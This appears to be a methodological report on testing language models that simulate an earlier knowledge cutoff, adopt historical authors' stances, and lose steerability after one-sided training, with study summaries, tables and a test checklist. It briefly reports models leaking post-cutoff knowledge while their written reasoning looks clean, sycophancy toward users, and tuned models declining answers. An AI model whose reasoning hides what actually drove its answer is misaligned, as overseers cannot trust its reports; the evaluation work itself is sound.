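Llama 3.3 70B passed 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the combined prompt. With the plain instruction, it did slightly better when the cutoff was further from the event (74.9% at nine years, 67.3% at zero). Step-by-step reasoning helped here, raising the average to 82.2%, probably because the model only has to compare the event's date with the cutoff and withhold the fact. It doesn't have to reason as if it didn't know the fact.

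The right answer at every cutoff in this test is "no", so a model that answered "no" to everything would get a perfect score. Some of the improvement could come from a general tendency to deny knowledge, which would also make the model deny knowledge of events from before the cutoff. To check for this, the test needed an equal number of questions about those earlier events.

A correct answer can also reveal knowledge from after the cutoff. Asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, with a memory ending in December 2020, one output began with the exact date in June 2021 when the country's legislature voted to do so. It then stated that this was after the cutoff and answered "no". The answer was right, but the text would be unusable for simulating a writer in 2020.

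### Comparing pretended ignorance with real ignorance

A model told to ignore an outcome should forecast like one that has never seen it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine tuned models, three of them reasoning models, on resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The paper gives the total number of questions as both 470 and 477. About 200 were resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the answers. The other 276 or so were supposed to have been resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers told each model to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then compared its forecasts on the two sets.

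They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for something that happened scores 0.01, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

If the instruction worked perfectly and the sets were equally difficult, the models would score the same on both. Without the instruction, they did much better on the questions whose answers they had seen. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because election results and wars appear in training data far more often than company figures.

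Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. An opening illustration gives Brier scores of 0.11 without the instruction, 0.13 with it and 0.26 for real ignorance, which would mean that the instruction closed only 13% of the gap. The remaining gap averaged 0.064 for the ordinary models and 0.086 for the reasoning models, or about 0.07 overall, and these figures agree better with 48%.

#### Clean reasoning can hide a leak

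When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning, the remaining gap rose to 0.097 for the reasoning models and hardly changed for the others. Yet an automated check found no mention of anything from after the cutoff in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations and 98.2% of the ordinary models'. People who checked a sample of 36 explanations agreed with the automated result 94% of the time.

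One forecasting question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. A Gemini model wrote that such ceasefires were rare and suggested a starting estimate of 10% to 20%. It then forecast 4%, which was closer to the truth. The lower figure may reflect knowledge of the outcome or an ordinary adjustment for the circumstances of that war. One explanation isn't enough to tell which, so Li and colleagues recommend looking for leakage in the scores over many questions.

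Other leaks are obvious from the model's answer. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, another Gemini model answered with certainty that one would. It explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the new membership, which they did in March 2023.

Reasoning models had a larger gap, although they did better on the Tokyo type of question. The two tests require different things. In the Tokyo question, a model that detects the trap can work out that the tester wants the original plan. A question about a ceasefire has no such obvious alternative, so the model has to give an honest probability despite having learned the outcome. Reasoning models may also remember more outcomes, which could give them a larger gap even if they were no worse at following the instruction. Only three of the nine models were reasoning models.

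#### Could the unseen questions have been harder?

Human forecasters did about equally well on the two sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The difference of 0.011 is much smaller than the models' gap of about 0.07. (The paper compares it with a gap of 0.13, but that appears to use the models' scores without the cutoff instruction.)

But this comparison doesn't account for how much further ahead the models had to forecast on the second set. The researchers used human forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened, when people could read the latest news, while the models had to answer every question as if it were January 2023. A model that fully followed this instruction would look ahead at most about 15 months for the first set, but at least two years for the second. It would probably do worse on the second set even with no leakage, so the 52% may be too high.

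Some questions may have had the opposite effect, making the measured gap too small, because models could have seen outcomes that the paper treats as unknown. One such question asked whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 2025. The paper illustrates it with a Gemini model whose reported cutoff is January 2025, but the ceasefire began on 27 November 2024.

The best evidence of leakage comes from a comparison of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 that avoids both problems. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's around the end of that year, so only DeepSeek-V3.2's training data could contain the answers to questions from the last three months of 2024.

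| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from late 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| Questions unknown to both | 0.21 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek was slightly worse at forecasting events after both models' training cutoffs, but much better on the questions from late 2024. Since both models answered the same questions, difficulty can't explain this. Each model's errors also jumped at its own training cutoff instead of at a shared date. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is good evidence that the instruction didn't remove what DeepSeek had learned in training.

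### Which year does the model treat as the present?

A model can give a definite answer to "Who is the president?" only if it has an estimate of the current year, and a simulated cutoff has to replace that estimate. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* finds that models have at least two such estimates, and that a prompt affects them differently.

The study followed two measures through the training of OLMo 2. The first is the year implied by verb tenses, described at the start of this report. The second is the year the model states when prompted, for example, to write a story about the current year.

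The base models gave no consistent answer to the direct question. Across ten wordings, the 1-billion-parameter version gave an average year of 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and its confidence in the year it named averaged 6%. After instruction tuning, it gave 2023 for every wording, with 60% confidence. Part of the difference could come from the prompts, because the base model received texts to continue and the tuned model received instructions. The year implied by verb tenses, in contrast, was already 2023 at the end of the base model's training and stayed close to that afterwards.

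To find out what tuning contributed, the researchers repeated the tuning with modified data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the tuned model still gave a consistent answer, but the year was 2021. When they shifted all the years in the data by a fixed amount, the year the model gave shifted with them. Learning to follow instructions therefore made the answer consistent, and the dates in the tuning data determined the year.

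A prompt can easily change which year the model says it is. The researchers tuned a version of OLMo 2 with the year in its system prompt, then tried 351 different years. The model stated the year it was given 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses implied that year only 1.7% of the time. The tenses always implied a present between 2019 and 2030. When told that it was 1988, the model would state 1988 but continue "In 2005 there" with "was" rather than "will be".

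Newer models showed a similar split, though less consistently. Qwen 3.5 9B stated the right year every time, but its tenses matched that year in only 1.1% of cases. Qwen 3.5 27B's tenses matched in 53.3%, the highest figure for any model. These percentages count only exact matches, not cases where the implied year moved part of the way. They also measure grammar in one kind of sentence, not factual knowledge. But they show why a tester shouldn't take a model saying "It is 2018" as evidence that a simulated cutoff has worked.

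The study also asked for the latest instance of each of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. This table shows how the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 responded.

| Response | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date for 2023 | 4% | 25% |
| Real but out of date | 81% | 16% |
| Made up | 15% | 5% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 54% |

(The 16% is what remains after subtracting the other three figures.) The base models usually gave an old answer, though their verb tenses implied that the present was about 2023. The tuned models more often declined to answer. In a cutoff test, such a refusal can be mistaken for obeying the cutoff. If a tuned model under a 2018 cutoff answers that it doesn't know the next Olympic host, the tester should check whether it would also have refused without the cutoff.

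### Models that really lack later knowledge

*A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English printed between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. Because the training data contains no later text, apart from errors, the model can't leak knowledge from after 1913.

#### Tuning with a limited vocabulary

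Modern answers in the tuning data would have undone much of this work. The developers therefore built each answer from a passage printed before the cutoff. A program rejected any answer containing a word or number that wasn't in the passage, apart from common function words such as "the" and minor variations in form.

The developers made two tuned versions of TypewriterLM. One was trained on 1,030 examples; Claude Opus wrote most of the questions, and people checked them. For the other, the developers trained TypewriterLM to write a question for a given answer, and kept 287,860 question-answer pairs that a modern model judged coherent. The modern models that wrote or selected the questions could still have had some influence on what the tuned versions learned to discuss.

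#### The event benchmark

To check the cutoff, the developers collected 2,344 events dated 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how poorly the model predicted each event's description and year, in *bits per byte*, which is the loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the text's length in bytes. The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat across the decades, as one would expect if its training data covered nearly all of the events.

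A model that is surprised by later events might still recall a few facts about them, so the developers also asked directly about 1,744 of the events. Each question described an event, and the model had to give the year and explain the event. A strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the description, while a relaxed standard required only the detail. This table gives the percentage of events that each version recalled.

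| Version | To 1913, strict | To 1913, relaxed | After 1913, strict | After 1913, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Tuned on 1,030 examples | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Tuned on 287,860 examples | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Recall of later events was below 1%, but the model also failed on most of the earlier events, which it should have known. This makes the low leakage less impressive. By the relaxed standard, the more heavily tuned version recalled later events about 3% as often as earlier ones. A few of the later events it recalled may have been lucky guesses.

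Tuning improved recall of earlier events several times over, so the base model probably knew more than it could express when questioned. (Talkie, the model with a 1930 cutoff, improved similarly, from 2.9% to 34.5% by the strict standard.) Comparing base and tuned models only on direct questions would therefore make tuning appear to add knowledge.

The developers traced some of the leaks. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* was probably the source of TypewriterLM's information that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The catalogue gives every volume in that series the date of the first, 1882, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for the same reason. The developers warn that social values from after 1913 could also have leaked in and would be harder to detect.

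#### Using such a model as a control

A tester could ask TypewriterLM and a modern model with a simulated 1913 cutoff how likely a war between the great powers is in the next five years. A much higher probability from the modern model would suggest hindsight, but the modern model is also far more capable and might simply draw better conclusions from the same evidence.

For recent dates, the control can match much more closely. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained a series of models with yearly cutoffs and found that each was worse at predicting text from after its own cutoff. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, describe a similar family of tuned models that can hold a conversation. A version from 2018 could answer the Tokyo question without role-playing an earlier date.

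*DatedGPT* also measures how much knowledge of later years improves results in one task. The researchers scored each year's financial headlines with the model trained up to the previous year, then with the latest model in the series. For the tuned models, the return on a portfolio based on these scores rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A follow-up test could instruct the latest model to follow a simulated cutoff for each year. If the instruction worked, the return should fall back to about 28.3 basis points.

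### A checklist for testing a simulated cutoff

A test should include all four kinds of question in this table. The examples assume the model's knowledge is supposed to stop at the end of 2018.

| What to test | Question | Consistent with the cutoff | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Who won the 2022 men's football World Cup? | Not yet known | Argentina |
| Indirect consequences | When will Tokyo host the Summer Olympics? | 2020 | 2021 |
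| Word meanings | What is a lockdown? | A security measure, as in a prison or school | An order to stay at home in a pandemic |
| Facts that should still be known | Who won the 2014 men's football World Cup? | Germany | Not known |

The last row detects a model that simply denies knowing things. It should contain about as many questions as the first row, including some about events shortly before the cutoff.

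- Find the expected answers in sources from before the cutoff. For the Africa Cup question, this would have revealed that nobody had yet chosen a host.
- Ask every question without a cutoff first. If the model doesn't know that the Games took place in 2021, an answer of 2020 isn't evidence that it has ignored anything.
- Repeat the questions with a cutoff at the end of 2022. The model should then give 2021 for the Olympics. If it still gives 2020, it may be responding to the mere presence of a cutoff instead of the date.
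- Count refusals, changed answers and correct answers separately, and record the probabilities of the earlier and later answers where the model provides them.
- Search any written reasoning for later facts, but don't treat a clean explanation as proof that nothing leaked.
- Give the base and tuned models the same unfinished newspaper article, dated once in 2018 and once in 2022, that breaks off just before the year of the Tokyo Games. Compare how far the date changes the log-odds of 2020 against 2021 in each model. If the change is much smaller in the tuned model, even after recalibration, tuning has probably weakened the effect of the date.

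## Testing whether a cue changes the stance

A text can have the right style for its date and still argue for something its supposed author opposed. In an invented example, a model receives the heading "National League for Opposing Woman Suffrage, 1911" and continues, "It is with some reluctance that we must own the justice of the ladies' claim." A date judge would probably accept this sentence, but the League existed to argue the opposite. Stance therefore needs its own test, like Underwood and colleagues' question about Macaulay.

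Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a gap of this kind with 15 historical characters, ten real people and five typical figures of a period. A system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B who the character was, how they spoke and what they could have known. The model always answered in character when asked for the character's name, birthplace or era. On open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its answers averaged only 59 on a scale from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character). Fine-tuning on 300 answers per character raised the average to 87. A language model rated the answers on manner as well as opinion, so stance may account for only part of the shortfall.

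Even a stance that appears in the first answer may not last. The researchers had the fine-tuned models state a false belief from the character's time, then replied that many experts disagreed. The models maintained that position only 14% of the time.

### Setting up the test

The cues should come in opposing pairs. A model that always supports votes for women would pass a test that used only a suffragist's byline. For each pair, a tester can proceed as follows:

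1. Choose questions on which real texts by the two sides disagree, and check those texts instead of guessing what each side believed.
2. Ask each question with no cue, to find the default.
3. Ask it again under each of the two cues, changing nothing else.
4. Have the model choose between two written answers, and repeat the question with the answers in the opposite order.
5. Remove the answers and have the model respond in its own words. A judge who doesn't know the cue then rates the position on a scale from one side to the other.

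Both orders are needed because models often prefer a particular letter or position. Suppose that under the League's heading, "oppose" gets a probability of 0.8 as option A but only 0.3 as option B. The average is 0.55, so the model barely leans towards the League's view. A tester who used only the first order would have reported a strong effect.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show how much such details can affect the result. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 propositions that places people on an economic and a social axis. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and option order. Instruction wording, language and answer format all significantly affected a model's position. Making the model reason in free text before choosing also changed its position.

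They also point out that averaging over the orders puts a model exactly in the centre if it answers at random or always picks the first option. A score near the centre may therefore mean that the model is moderate or that it ignored the content of the questions. Opposing cues help distinguish the two, since a moderate model may still change its answers when the cue changes.

A tester should also count neutral answers separately. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared three matched pairs of base and tuned models on political questions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. A test without a neutral option would hide this change.

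Finally, the cue has to describe the writer of the text, not the user. If the prompt begins "I am a conservative", the model may change its answer to agree with the user, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies the user's identity, the user's opinion and the model's assigned persona independently, so the persona and the user can be on opposite sides.

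### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether post-training can make a model harder to steer. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. In one question, someone who disagrees with a team leader can either defend their own view or defer to the leader's experience. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values from Geert Hofstede's international surveys: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, need for predictability, competitiveness, long-term outlook and indulgence.

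For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, making twelve runs per model. They kept back every question about work or family, and a third of the rest, for testing. They trained all three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to give the favoured answer. They also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

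To steer a model, they described one side as a principle and ordered the model to follow it whatever it would otherwise prefer. This table shows the results for Llama 3.1 on the held-out questions, averaged over the twelve runs. Its last row and column are explained below.

| Stage | Chose the trained side by default | Steerable to both sides | Recognised both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
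| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

(The 50% follows from the design, because the researchers trained each dimension in both directions.)

Training thus moved the default entirely to the trained side, and the model almost stopped taking the other side when told to. Both effects extended to topics that the training had left out. On the work and family questions, the default was 99% and steerability about 1%, so the model had learned a general preference for one side of each value, not just a list of answers.

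Training produced a default even when the preference labels disagreed. In the RLHF runs with the weakest KL penalty, the default reached 92% when all the labels favoured the same side, 93% when a quarter favoured the other side, and 70% when 45% did. This fits the reweighting formula, which amplifies small differences in reward when the penalty is weak.

A model trained with DPO can adopt a strong default without losing steerability. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every penalty strength, but steerability and recognition both stayed above 80% under the strongest penalty and fell below 25% under the weakest.

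#### Free-form answers changed later

The training used only multiple-choice questions, but it also affected the models' free-form answers. A language model rated each of these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced. In this table for Llama 3.1, a default rating of 7 means full agreement with the trained side, and a 7 in the last column means the model fully adopted the other side on request.

| Training updates | Steerable, forced choice | Free-form default | Free-form, told to take the other side |
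|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 48 updates, the model had lost most of its steerability in the forced choice but very little in free-form writing. Even after 1,314 updates, when it chose the trained answer almost every time, its free-form writing still leaned towards the requested side on average. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form steerability stayed high until it fell at the last two checkpoints. A forced choice can therefore greatly overstate how far a model has lost the ability to write from another point of view.

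The RLHF results were less consistent. In the forced choice, steerability fell faster with a weaker penalty. But in free-form writing, the models with a strong penalty (β = 10) ended lower, at 4.31, than those with a weak one (β = 1,000), at 5.38. Neither result for the strong penalty is very reliable. Those models gave the two answer letters only 13% of the probability, so the forced choice compared two unlikely outputs, and the judge rejected about three in ten of their free-form answers as unusable.

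### Unable to tell, or unwilling to say

A model may fail to take the requested side because it can't identify the answer that fits, or because it can identify that answer but doesn't choose it. Dierking and colleagues used their recognition question to distinguish these cases. The question is the same as the steering prompt except that it asks the model to match an answer to the principle. A model that answers it correctly but fails under steering can identify the right answer but doesn't choose it. If a model fails both, the researchers conclude that it can't identify the right answer.

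Most steering failures came with a recognition failure, so the researchers attribute only a small share to refusal. But a low recognition score does not by itself show that a model can't tell which answer fits which principle. To pass, a model has to pick the right answer for both principles. A model that guessed independently each time would pass 25% of the time, while one that always picked the trained answer would never pass. Llama's 11% is below the rate for guessing, which suggests that it often picked the trained answer regardless of the question. Its free-form writing shows that it still partly understood the other side. One-sided training may have taught the model to choose certain answers whenever two options appear, without removing its knowledge of which view each answer expresses.

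A tester could check this by showing the model one answer at a time and asking which of the two principles the answer follows. The model would then choose between two descriptions, neither of which its training had taught it to favour.

Llama's recovery after training on recognition questions alone also suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. Practice with similar prompts can't easily explain the whole recovery, because steerability also recovered in free-form writing, where there were no options to choose between. Steerability there reached 6.63, higher than the original 6.28. However, about 13% of the free-form answers were unusable, and the training lowered the default to 35% in one of the twelve runs. Spectrum Tuning similarly restored much of what instruction tuning had removed.

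### How far the result carries over

Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one side of one dispute at a time. Post-training for deployed models combines many aims, so they say their experiments aren't meant to characterise those models. They also compared each model with its own starting point, which for GPT-4.1 mini was already a tuned assistant. The results show that one-sided post-training can damage steerability, but they don't show how often ordinary post-training does.

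The cue was also unusually direct, because a principle specifies what to believe, whereas a model has to infer that from a byline or date. A byline could be less effective than a principle because the model may not have learned the writer's views, or more effective because documents in the original training data came with bylines and not with instructions to follow a principle.

In another experiment, the researchers used groups of people as the two sides, which is closer to an author cue. They chose Pew Research Center survey questions that most very liberal Democrats answered differently from most very conservative Republicans. Before training, Llama 3.1 gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the held-out questions, and only 46% of the questions were steerable. One-sided training reduced the steerable share to 31%, a much smaller fall than with the cultural values, though the share was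 also lower to begin with.

Recognition rose from 13% to 33% during the same training, so steerability and recognition don't always fall together. The starting figures were low, which shows that a model can have trouble with identity cues before any one-sided training. Training on recognition helped again, raising steerability to 66%.

### Political identities and names as cues

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar and colleagues (2023), an early study measuring opinions in language models, compared models' answers with survey responses. According to a summary in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* by Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), the opinions of models trained with RLHF were closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, and telling a model to answer as another group did surprisingly little to change this.

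Bućan and colleagues found that the stances of recent deployed models were far easier to change. They gave system prompts describing twelve political characters in detail to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, then asked each model 70 forced-choice questions. The character accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between models accounted for less than 3%. The most authoritarian character lowered the average score from about 56 to about 6 on a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty).

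These models could evidently still choose another side's answers. But the characters were designed to be far apart, which makes the percentages high, and their descriptions practically supplied the answers. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the forced choice may also exaggerate the effect.

Their results show why a tester should report the start and end points as well as the distance moved. The most right-wing economic character moved the models 52 points on average, and the most left-wing one moved them 38. Most of the models started on the left and had less distance to cover in that direction, so the gap doesn't show that they move right more readily. They finished 8 points from the left-wing extreme and 11 from the right-wing one.

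All seven models also ended further from the target when the prompt combined left-wing economics with traditional social values, or right-wing economics with progressive ones, than they did with the more familiar pairings. This is a reason to include writers with unusual combinations of views in tests of author cues, such as Ernest Belfort Bax, a British socialist who wrote against votes for women.

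#### Base and tuned models given the same identities

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions. Each model answered 59 economics survey questions in its own words, as a Democrat, a Republican, a very liberal person, a very conservative person, a Protestant or someone with a high income. Another model then assigned each answer to one of the survey's four options.

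In this table, the error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey, averaged over the six identities and a condition with no identity. The last two columns give the differences between groups relative to the real differences, so 1 would be correct.

| Model | Error, base | Error, tuned | Group differences, base | Group differences, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
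| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

The tuned models responded more strongly to the identity than the base models did, but matched real opinion less closely. They made the differences between groups twice as large as the real ones, while the base models made them about 30% too small. Part of the exaggeration may come from overconfidence, which also widened the gap between the two headings in the earlier example of "upon" and "on".

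The base models weren't very accurate either. Their error was about the same as the 0.271 produced by giving each of the four options an equal share, although they did clearly better than an equal split on a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option. The prompts also differed, since the base models continued an interview and the tuned models received an instruction. Still, the direction was the same in all three pairs.

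When the researchers asked the models to estimate the percentages directly, the tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Olmo 3 32B did better than the base versions, and the two versions of Olmo 3 7B were about equal. Tuning therefore hadn't removed the information about what these groups think, but the tuned models didn't reproduce the same spread of opinion when they wrote as members of a group.

#### When the cue is a politician's name

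Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, used real people as cues. They told tuned models to act as each of 710 members of the European Parliament and gave them speeches for and against 47 proposals, with the speakers' names and parties removed. They then compared the models' votes with the members' actual votes.

The metric was a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model's predictions of each kind of vote are right with the share of actual votes of that kind it predicts correctly. Always predicting a vote in favour would score 0.666. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.681 with only the politician's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with all the details, such as age, country and political group. The best result, from Llama 3.1 70B with all the details, was 0.793.

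A name alone had almost no effect on the smaller model, probably because it had learned little about most of the politicians. Its written reasoning mentioned the correct political group at least once for only 150 of the 653. If a byline fails to change a model's stance, a tester should check whether the model can correctly state the author's views before concluding that it can't be steered.

The models' defaults also seem to have interfered. With an ordinary assistant prompt, Llama 3.1 70B voted for all but four of the proposals. It predicted the votes of centrist and centre-left politicians best, and those of groups at either end of the political spectrum worst. When the researchers replaced the speeches with ones arguing the opposite, the predicted votes of politicians at the extremes changed much more than those of centrists. So a politician's name and party can give a model a stance that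 a few contrary arguments undo. The study had no base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning caused this.

### When a firm default is wanted

Developers sometimes intend a model to hold its position. Post-training is meant to make some behaviour reliable, and a model that adopts any view on request gives whoever writes its system prompt a great deal of influence. Bućan and colleagues warn that users may then receive political views they can neither see nor contest, and that this matters most in teaching, where students are least able to challenge what they read. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that some researchers call a model's adaptation to a political identity steerability, while others study much the same behaviour under the name of sycophancy.

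The case for steerability is that people reasonably disagree, and one set of values can't serve them all. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default but should stop once it learns the user is vegan. A historian who wants to understand the League's supporters likewise needs a model that can present their arguments as they would have made them.

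Steerability seems easier to justify for a text with a stated author, because the reader knows whose opinion it is meant to express. A firm default makes more sense when a user asks the assistant for its own advice. Results from the models trained on recognition show that the two are compatible. The tester should list in advance any requests the developer intends the model to refuse, such as those for propaganda that incites violence, and report those results separately.

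Developers can also set the default directly. Dierking and colleagues propose choosing a target mix of views, q, and penalising the model for departing from it. If p is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce, the best compromise gives each view s a share of

share(s) ∝ p(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α

where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). Suppose RLHF would produce one view 99% of the time and the target is an even split. With α at one half, the less common view rises from 1% to about 9%. In two small trials, this kind of training moved the default closer to its target while still increasing the reward on another value. The researchers haven't yet established whether it also preserves the ability to take either side on request.

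## When the assistant persona overrides the document framing

A tuned model given a heading dated 1913 may write modern prose because it responds as the assistant instead of continuing the document. The same result could come from limited knowledge of the period, an unclear prompt or a judge that mistakes old prose for new. These explanations predict different results when a tester changes the prompt format and the model. None of the studies described so far ran the full comparison for authors, dates or genres, but several others have run parts of it.

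### Signs of override

In these invented examples, the prompt supplies a heading and an opening sentence, and the tester wants the rest of the document.

| Sign | What the model writes | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the passage as a task | "This passage introduces radium and notes that it has many uses." | The prompt never asked for a continuation |
| Steps outside the frame | "It was not yet known in 1913 how dangerous radium is." | The model is predicting a modern editor's note |
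| Modern explanatory prose | "Radium plays a key role in three areas: medicine, industry and research." | The model saw little prose from the period in training |
| Balance from a partisan author | Under the anti-suffrage League's heading: "Both sides of this debate raise valid concerns." | The model doesn't know what the League stood for |
| Return to the default | Two paragraphs of Edwardian prose, then "In summary, radium offers both promise and risk." | A distant heading has less effect on the base model too |

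Since each of these signs can have a cause other than the persona, a tester should also check whether the text resembles the model's default output. Suppose the model, without a cue, writes about radium in short sections with a closing summary. If its 1913 entry has the same sections and summary, the persona is a likely cause. If the entry is in the ornate prose of the 1850s, the model has responded to the date but imitates the style of 1913 poorly. A tester can distinguish these two failures by measuring how far each output is from the no-cue outputs and from real entries.

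### The crossed test

The tester gives the same cue to the base and tuned models in eight ways:

| Model | Chat template | System prompt | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No | No | Document, then instruction |
| Tuned | No | No | Document, then instruction |
| Tuned | Yes | No | Document, then instruction |
| Tuned | Yes | Yes | Document, then instruction |

Each of the eight setups is tested with a right cue, a wrong cue and no cue, which makes 24 conditions. With twenty topics and 25 samples per topic in each condition, that comes to 12,000 texts. The table leaves out the base model with the chat template because a base model may never have learned what the template's markup means.

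Two details can spoil the comparison. Some templates insert a system prompt when the tester supplies none, which printing the final string before running anything will reveal. The document's position in the template also matters. In the user's turn, it looks like something to respond to, while at the start of the assistant's turn it is text the model has apparently begun writing, which is closer to document framing. The tester should use one position throughout or test both.

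This table gives invented results for five situations. A judge labels each text "period" or "modern", and each figure is the difference in the log-odds of a "period" label between the 1913 and 2020 headings. The first column of figures comes from real entries from those years.

| Likely explanation | Real entries | Base, document | Tuned, document, no template | Tuned, document, template | Tuned, instruction, template |
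|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The template brings in the assistant | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuning weakened the response in every format | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The prompt was unclear | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| The model knows too little about the period | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The judge can't tell the periods apart | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the problem is an unclear prompt, the tuned model mishandles the pasted document but does well with a plain request, and rewording the prompt should fix it. If tuning weakened the response in every format, the persona may be present even without the chat markup, or the model may have lost some of its ability to use the heading. The persona would be the more likely explanation if the output resembles the assistant's default style. Asking the tuned model which of the two periods a passage comes from can show whether it still distinguishes them.

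The table can't show whether tuning has changed the model's default style. All the effects might be about 4 while the tuned model still rarely writes period prose under the 1913 heading, so the tester should also report how often each style appears.

The runs with a system prompt show whether that prompt causes the assistant persona to override the document framing. The genre experiment with ChatGPT's leaked prompt, described earlier, is a good reason to include them.

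#### What partial versions of the test have found

The closest published design is in *As a Language Model*, where Maczan (2026) compared eight base models of up to 9 billion parameters with their tuned versions. He asked them questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?" and counted disclaimers like "I'm just an AI". Disclaimers appeared in 12% of responses from the base models, 36% from the tuned models without the chat template, and 53% from the tuned models with it. Removing the template eliminated 17 points of the 41-point gap between tuned and base models. The other 24 points remained, so testing a tuned model in plain text doesn't fully remove the assistant persona.

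These questions invite a model to describe itself, which an encyclopedia heading doesn't do. The rates could be quite different for documents.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of the chat template make output less varied. They gave tuned models the full template, the same layout with meaningless markers, the plain words "user" and "assistant", or the request alone. Across five models and nine tasks, the request alone produced more varied output than the full template in 41 of 45 comparisons. Plain role labels still narrowed the output, so a tester who deletes the special markers but leaves "User:" and "Assistant:" has kept part of the chat cue.

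But a bare request is still an instruction. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) came closer to document framing by giving models a story premise and the first 20 tokens of a human story. In five model families, the tuned versions wrote less varied stories than the base versions, even when both received the input as text to complete. The chat template usually reduced variety further. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) illustrates the template's effect with metaphors about time from fourteen models. Most of the metaphors written with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while those written without it also compared time to a mirror, an architect or a currency.

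All three studies measured variety. Removing the template could make a model's entries on radium more varied without making them more Edwardian, so the test still needs the right and wrong headings.

#### When the base model is already part assistant

A base model is a good control only if its developers kept assistant-style data out of its training. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a fiction model whose developers started from Ministral 3 14B Base so that they would have fewer assistant habits to remove. They still saw substantial instruction-following, and suspect that the base model had been trained on instruction-like data. If such a base model responds weakly to a date, its tuned version may too, and a tester could mistake a shared assistant habit for missing knowledge. Adding an older base model to the comparison would help, though it may be less capable.

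### Scoring successive stretches

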